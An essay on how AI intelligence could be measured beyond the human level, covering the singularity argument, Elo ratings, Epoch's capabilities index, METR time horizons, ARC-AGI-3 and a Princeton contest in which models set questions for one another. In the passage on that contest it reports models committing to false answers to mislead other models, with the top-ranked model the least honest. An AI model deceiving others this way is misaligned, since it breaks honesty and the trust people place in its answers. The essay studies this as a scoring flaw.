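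Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore allows only measures that agree well enough with our intuitions about intelligence. But we can't choose between logits and odds by intuition, even for people taking an ordinary test. He also shows how to replace intelligence in the argument with a more specific capacity, such as programming ability. This makes the argument clearer, but it still requires ratios of that capacity.

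In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the evidence for the thesis. Chalmers's main example is that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one case from the early days of computing can't show that the relationship will hold over many generations of machines, because early researchers in any field can make the easy discoveries. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design computers, so design ability isn't the same as intelligence. He also finds it unclear why we should call the difference between Turing and an average person small.

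Chalmers himself considers diminishing returns the most serious obstacle of this kind. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain, then a 2.5% gain and so on, intelligence would level off about 21% above where it started. Thorstad argues that returns do diminish, and cites research on several tasks, including chess and Go, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

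The evidence from games also depends on the scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, and each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten if we ignore draws. If each doubling of computing power added 120 points, it would double the program's odds against a fixed opponent. The same results would then show slow growth in Elo points but growth in odds proportional to computing power.

Rescaling can even remove an explosion. In his 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed that

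rate of change in intelligence = design effort / recalcitrance

where recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Suppose design effort is proportional to intelligence, I, and recalcitrance is proportional to 1/I, so that each unit is easier to gain than the last. The rate of change is then proportional to I². Starting from 1, intelligence might reach 2 after six months, 4 after nine months and infinity after twelve. But if we track 1/I instead, it falls by one-twelfth every month until it reaches zero. Recalcitrance is an amount of effort per unit, so without a unit of intelligence nobody can say whether it is rising or falling.

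Thorstad's best evidence avoids this difficulty because it concerns things we can count. Bostrom supported his assumption with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Thorstad points out that the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, so companies kept up the pace only by greatly increasing their research effort. In medicine, each billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

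Given these figures, machines that design other machines would probably also find each improvement harder than the last. But the figures show how much a fixed amount of research achieves, and in Chalmers's argument the amount of research would grow as the machines became more capable. Whether research would grow faster than the difficulty is an empirical question that neither Turing's career nor the history of computer chips is enough to answer.

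## Measuring systems that outperform people

Chess has a scale that already extends past the best human. The physicist Arpad Elo designed it for people, but it works just as well when one of the players is a program. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Player A's expected score against player B is

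E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a 200-point lead gives 0.76 and a 400-point lead gives 0.91. After the game, A's rating changes by K × (result − E), where K is a constant, usually 10 for grandmasters. A grandmaster who loses a game with an expected score of 0.76 therefore drops 7.6 points.

Magnus Carlsen set the human record for a chess Elo rating, 2882, in 2014. By 2020 the strongest program was rated 3558. The Elo formula gives a player rated 676 points below an opponent an expected score of 0.02 per game, which over 100 games might mean four draws and 96 losses. Programs have improved since then, so the gap is probably larger now.

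Elo's formula is the Rasch model in different units, with about 174 points to the logit. A given difference in ratings corresponds to the same odds of winning anywhere on the scale, but the scale has no true zero. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating wouldn't change any prediction, so a player at 2800 isn't twice as good as one at 1400.

### What a chess rating leaves out

A rating describes results against a particular pool of opponents. Chess programs now play nearly all their rated games against other programs, and people play against people, so only the few games between the two groups connect the two rating lists. Lowering every program's rating by 100 points would not change the predictions for games between programs, but it would raise Carlsen's expected score against the best program from 0.02 to 0.035.

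Draws also compress the scale near the top. Suppose the better of two programs wins one game in 100 and draws the rest. It scores 50.5%, which puts it 3.5 rating points ahead. Organisers of computer tournaments get more decisive games by starting from positions that favour one side. If the same program then wins 20 games in 100, loses five and draws 75, its lead is about 52 points, 15 times as large, although neither program has changed.

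Perfect play sets an upper limit on chess Elo ratings, which one estimate puts at around 3600. This limit comes from the game of chess, so we can't infer from it how intelligent a player could be.

### Epoch's capabilities index

Most tasks have no opponent, but a test question can serve as one if we count a right answer as a win. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a similar idea to put AI models on one scale. A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability, because weak models score close to 0% on a hard benchmark and strong models close to 100% on an easy one. But many models have taken several benchmarks, and these overlaps connect the easy benchmarks to the hard ones, much as Thurstone connected neighbouring age groups.

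The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. When its capability is one unit higher than the difficulty, it scores 73% if α is 1 and 88% if α is 2. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together.

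The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and 1.97. Epoch AI now publishes the index on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's score was between 1.3 and 1.5 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the old scale and is 1.15 times on the new one.

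Epoch AI regards equal steps on its scale as equal gains in capability, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. But this depends on the curve assumed to relate capability to benchmark scores. On a benchmark with an α of 1, a rise in score from 50% to 73% counts as much as a rise from 73% to 88%. A slightly different curve could fit the same scores about as well and would space the models differently.

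The index also counts each benchmark as a single item, however many questions it contains. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing the questions. They accept that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found a second factor, which its author named "Claudiness", that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

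The formula has no cutoff at the human level, and Epoch AI says the index has no maximum. But the index can only compare models above that level if they still fail some of the questions. Difficulty estimates are least certain for the hardest benchmarks. When every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, the scores show that it is hard but not how hard, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

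### How a straight line becomes exponential growth

According to Ho and colleagues, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also compared capability with the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The two were closely related:

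time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This table uses the formula to convert three further years of steady progress from GPT-5's level.

| Years after GPT-5 | Capability | Gain over the year | Time horizon | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | – | 3 hours | – |
| 1 | 3.20 | 0.55 | 23 hours | 20 hours |
| 2 | 3.75 | 0.55 | 175 hours | 152 hours |
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.55 | 1,330 hours | 1,155 hours |

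Progress is constant when measured in units of capability but accelerates when measured in hours. On a log scale of capability, the yearly gains would be 0.19, 0.16 and 0.14, so progress would be slowing down. The models would be in the same order on all three scales.

People who say that AI is accelerating therefore need to specify the unit. Epoch AI found that the best models had gained 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models gained six points a year. Ho and colleagues had already found that growth rose in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year.

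An abrupt bend is harder to attribute to the choice of unit than a gradual one. The best models are at almost the same level just before and just after the bend, so any smooth rescaling changes both rates by the same factor, and a rate that doubled in the original units also doubles in the new ones. Over several years, models move to a different part of the scale, where the rescaling may stretch distances more or less. A suitable rescaling can therefore turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line.

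An apparent acceleration in AI progress could still come from the choice of tests. Many benchmarks introduced in 2024 and later cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the tasks reasoning models are best at. Epoch AI acknowledges that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The method Ho and colleagues used to detect accelerations also falsely detected one in 38% of simulations that contained none.

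In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in the newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The models of late 2026 are much more capable than those of 2024, so "twice as fast" holds only if a point on the index means the same at both levels. Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

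The type of scale matters for safety work too. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the mathematics of reliability engineering and risk analysis requires variables with a known type of scale. For example, an engineer can't sensibly multiply a capability score by a probability of misuse if the score only shows which of two models is more capable.

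### METR's time horizon

To measure a model's time horizon, METR first records how long skilled people take on each task. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve on which the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Working time has a true zero, so the time horizon is on a ratio scale.

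*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Most of these tasks are in software, and all have answers that can be checked. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. It was doubling about every 3.6 months.

Suppose that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. A model that completes half of 27-hour tasks then completes a third of 54-hour tasks, two-thirds of 13.5-hour tasks and 80% of 6.75-hour tasks. Its time horizon is 27 hours at 50% reliability but 6.75 hours at 80%. The ratio between two models' horizons can also depend on the chosen success rate. At 50% reliability, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's at 719, about 2.5 times as long. At 80%, the newer model's horizon was only about 1.4 times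 as long.

A ratio of working times isn't a ratio of abilities. At 50% reliability, the working time was 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If minutes were units of ability, this 426-minute gain would mean that one update added more ability than all the AI research before it. Measured in doublings, the gain is a more modest 1.3, but a scale of doublings lacks the true zero that made time attractive as a measure.

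The length of a task also depends on whom METR times. On tasks taken from the maintenance of its own code, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to be timed. If experts were ten times as fast at everything, every horizon would fall by the same factor and the ratios between horizons would stay the same. But if they were ten times as fast at 27-hour tasks and only twice as fast at one-hour tasks, horizons of 27 hours and one hour would become 2.7 hours and half an hour, and their ratio would fall from 27 to 5.4.

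#### When nobody can do the task

METR can time a task only if somebody finishes it, and timing long tasks takes a lot of labor. If five people each attempted 20 tasks of 160 hours (about a working month), they would need 16,000 hours in total, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would pass a working month in about nine months and a 40-year career in about three and a half years, after which no individual could complete the tasks needed to measure them.

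The estimates are already uncertain where long tasks are scarce. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours after the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The set had few harder tasks for the model to fail, so METR could not determine the model's limit.

Some tasks have no human completion time to record because people have never completed them. Mathematicians working without AI failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years of trying, and we could not work out how long they would have needed from the hours they spent. Experts could guess how long an unsolved problem would take them, but then the unit would depend on their judgement.

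A task can also take a long time without being difficult. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to a million, one at a time, would take a person about 1,400 hours at five seconds each. A simple program can do it almost at once, so judged on that task alone, it would have a time horizon of at least 1,400 hours. METR's measure works best when longer tasks also require more planning and problem-solving, as they often do in software.

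When people and models can attempt the same task, researchers can also compare their results directly, without deciding how long the task is. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

### A test that reached its ceiling in eight months

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's ARC test, replaces static puzzles with small interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%.

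In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, behind the 79% Mowshowitz gives for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

The jump from under 1% to 100% is a poor measure of how much ability increased, because a model that could barely solve the hardest environment would score 100%, and so would one that solved them all easily. The designers could add harder environments, but if people couldn't solve them, the test would lose the human calibration that made its scores easy to interpret. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists as an open problem a general test that works above the human level and needs little or no human input. It suggests basing difficulty on the mathematics of program length instead of on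 human data.

### Questions that models set for one another

In *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (2026), Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues at Princeton University propose that models write the questions. They rate each model partly by how well its questions separate the other models from one another.

A simpler contest, in which one model questions another and wins whenever the other fails, would not reliably show which model is more intelligent. A model could win nearly every time by asking "What number am I thinking of?" It could also multiply two enormous prime numbers and ask for the factors, which it already knows.

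The Princeton rules give no reward for such questions. The model that sets a question offers two possible answers and commits to one. Several other models then assign a probability to each answer. The question-setter's reward rises with the variance of these probabilities across models. If nobody can know the answer, well-calibrated models should all assign 50%, so the variance and the reward are both zero. If three of five models assign 95% to the same answer and the other two assign 50%, the variance is about 0.05.

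Each model that answers loses points equal to the square of its error. Assigning 95% to the right answer loses 0.0025, assigning it 50% loses 0.25, and assigning 95% to the wrong answer loses about 0.90, so guessing confidently is a bad strategy. In each round, the organisers compare every model's rewards and losses with the average for the field, then add up the results over the whole game.

In a test of this method, 11 models played ten games of 20 rounds. In one version the questions were about the output of short computer programs, and in the other they were in ordinary language, such as whether Windsor in Canada lies farther south than Detroit. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both versions, and GPT-4o-mini came last. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their average results on ordinary benchmarks. The method therefore roughly reproduces the ranking from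 human-written tests, but this agreement can't show that it would still work where those tests fail.

One weakness is that a question-setter can commit to a false answer. One model asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". In the programming version, 87% of commitments were true, but false ones earned 2.4 times as much as true ones. GPT-5.5, the winner, was the least honest question-setter, while Claude Opus 4.8 committed to the true answer 97.5% of the time and ranked lower than expected. Predicting and misleading others takes intelligence, but a score that rewards it partly measures how willing a model is to deceive.

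These scores don't have equal units that carry over to another contest. Adding several weak models to the field would raise the other models' scores without any improvement in those models. A model can't lose less than zero points on a question, and the variance can't exceed 0.25, so a model far ahead of the rest might score little more than one slightly ahead. The researchers suggest using Elo-style ratings instead when the field of models changes, but those would also depend on the pool of opponents.

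#### Whether an absolute scale can go further

Han and colleagues argue that testing beyond the human level is inherently difficult with absolute scales. Above that level, human examiners may not know which tasks are both hard and possible to check, so writing more questions won't be enough. Hernández-Orallo claims the opposite for C-test ONE, in which a small model grades the difficulty of sequences before any model has solved them. He adds that scales based on a population's results can't grade the difficulty of a question that nobody has answered.

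In C-test ONE, the examiner can be less capable than the test-taker, because the examiner starts with the rule and only has to produce the sequence, whereas the test-taker has to infer the rule from the sequence. But examiners can't construct every task this way. For tasks such as finding the first cure for a disease or proving an open conjecture, nobody has the answer yet.

Han and colleagues' approach covers more kinds of question, including some that no one can check, but its scores compare models only with one another. C-test ONE gives a grade that doesn't change when new models arrive, but it covers only sequences, and the grade depends on the reference machine. An examiner could combine the two by including some C-test items in every contest, to show at least whether the whole field had improved.

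### Superintelligence as a multiple of a human gap

Some definitions of superintelligence require more than a ranking of abilities. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines it as AI that, in virtually all cognitive tasks, leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. Comparing these two leads requires a scale with equal units that extends beyond the human range.

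Even in chess, the result depends on the scale. Suppose the median professional has a rating of 2500, the level required for the grandmaster title. The human record of 2882 is 382 points higher. If a superintelligent player must exceed the record by twice that gap, the required rating is 2882 + 2 × 382 = 3646. That is higher than the estimate for perfect play, so even a player who never made a mistake might not qualify.

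We can also express the ratings as odds, giving the professional a strength of 1. Carlsen's strength at his peak was then 9, a lead of 8, so the threshold is 9 + 2 × 8 = 25. This corresponds to a rating of about 3060, and in 2020 the best program was rated nearly 500 points higher. Chess programs therefore became superintelligent years ago on the odds scale, though they may never do so on the rating scale.

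For AI in general, the choice could move the date when models reach the threshold by years. On the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's first scale, experts were at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53, and the lab projected that the best models would reach the top performers in October 2027. A threshold twice that gap above the top performers would be 8.51, which models would reach in about August 2032 at the same pace. But if each unit on the scale represented a tenfold increase in ability, the threshold would be 5.0, and models would reach it in about May 2028. Neither date is a serious forecast, since the lab has dropped that scale, but the definition gives no reason to prefer one over the other.
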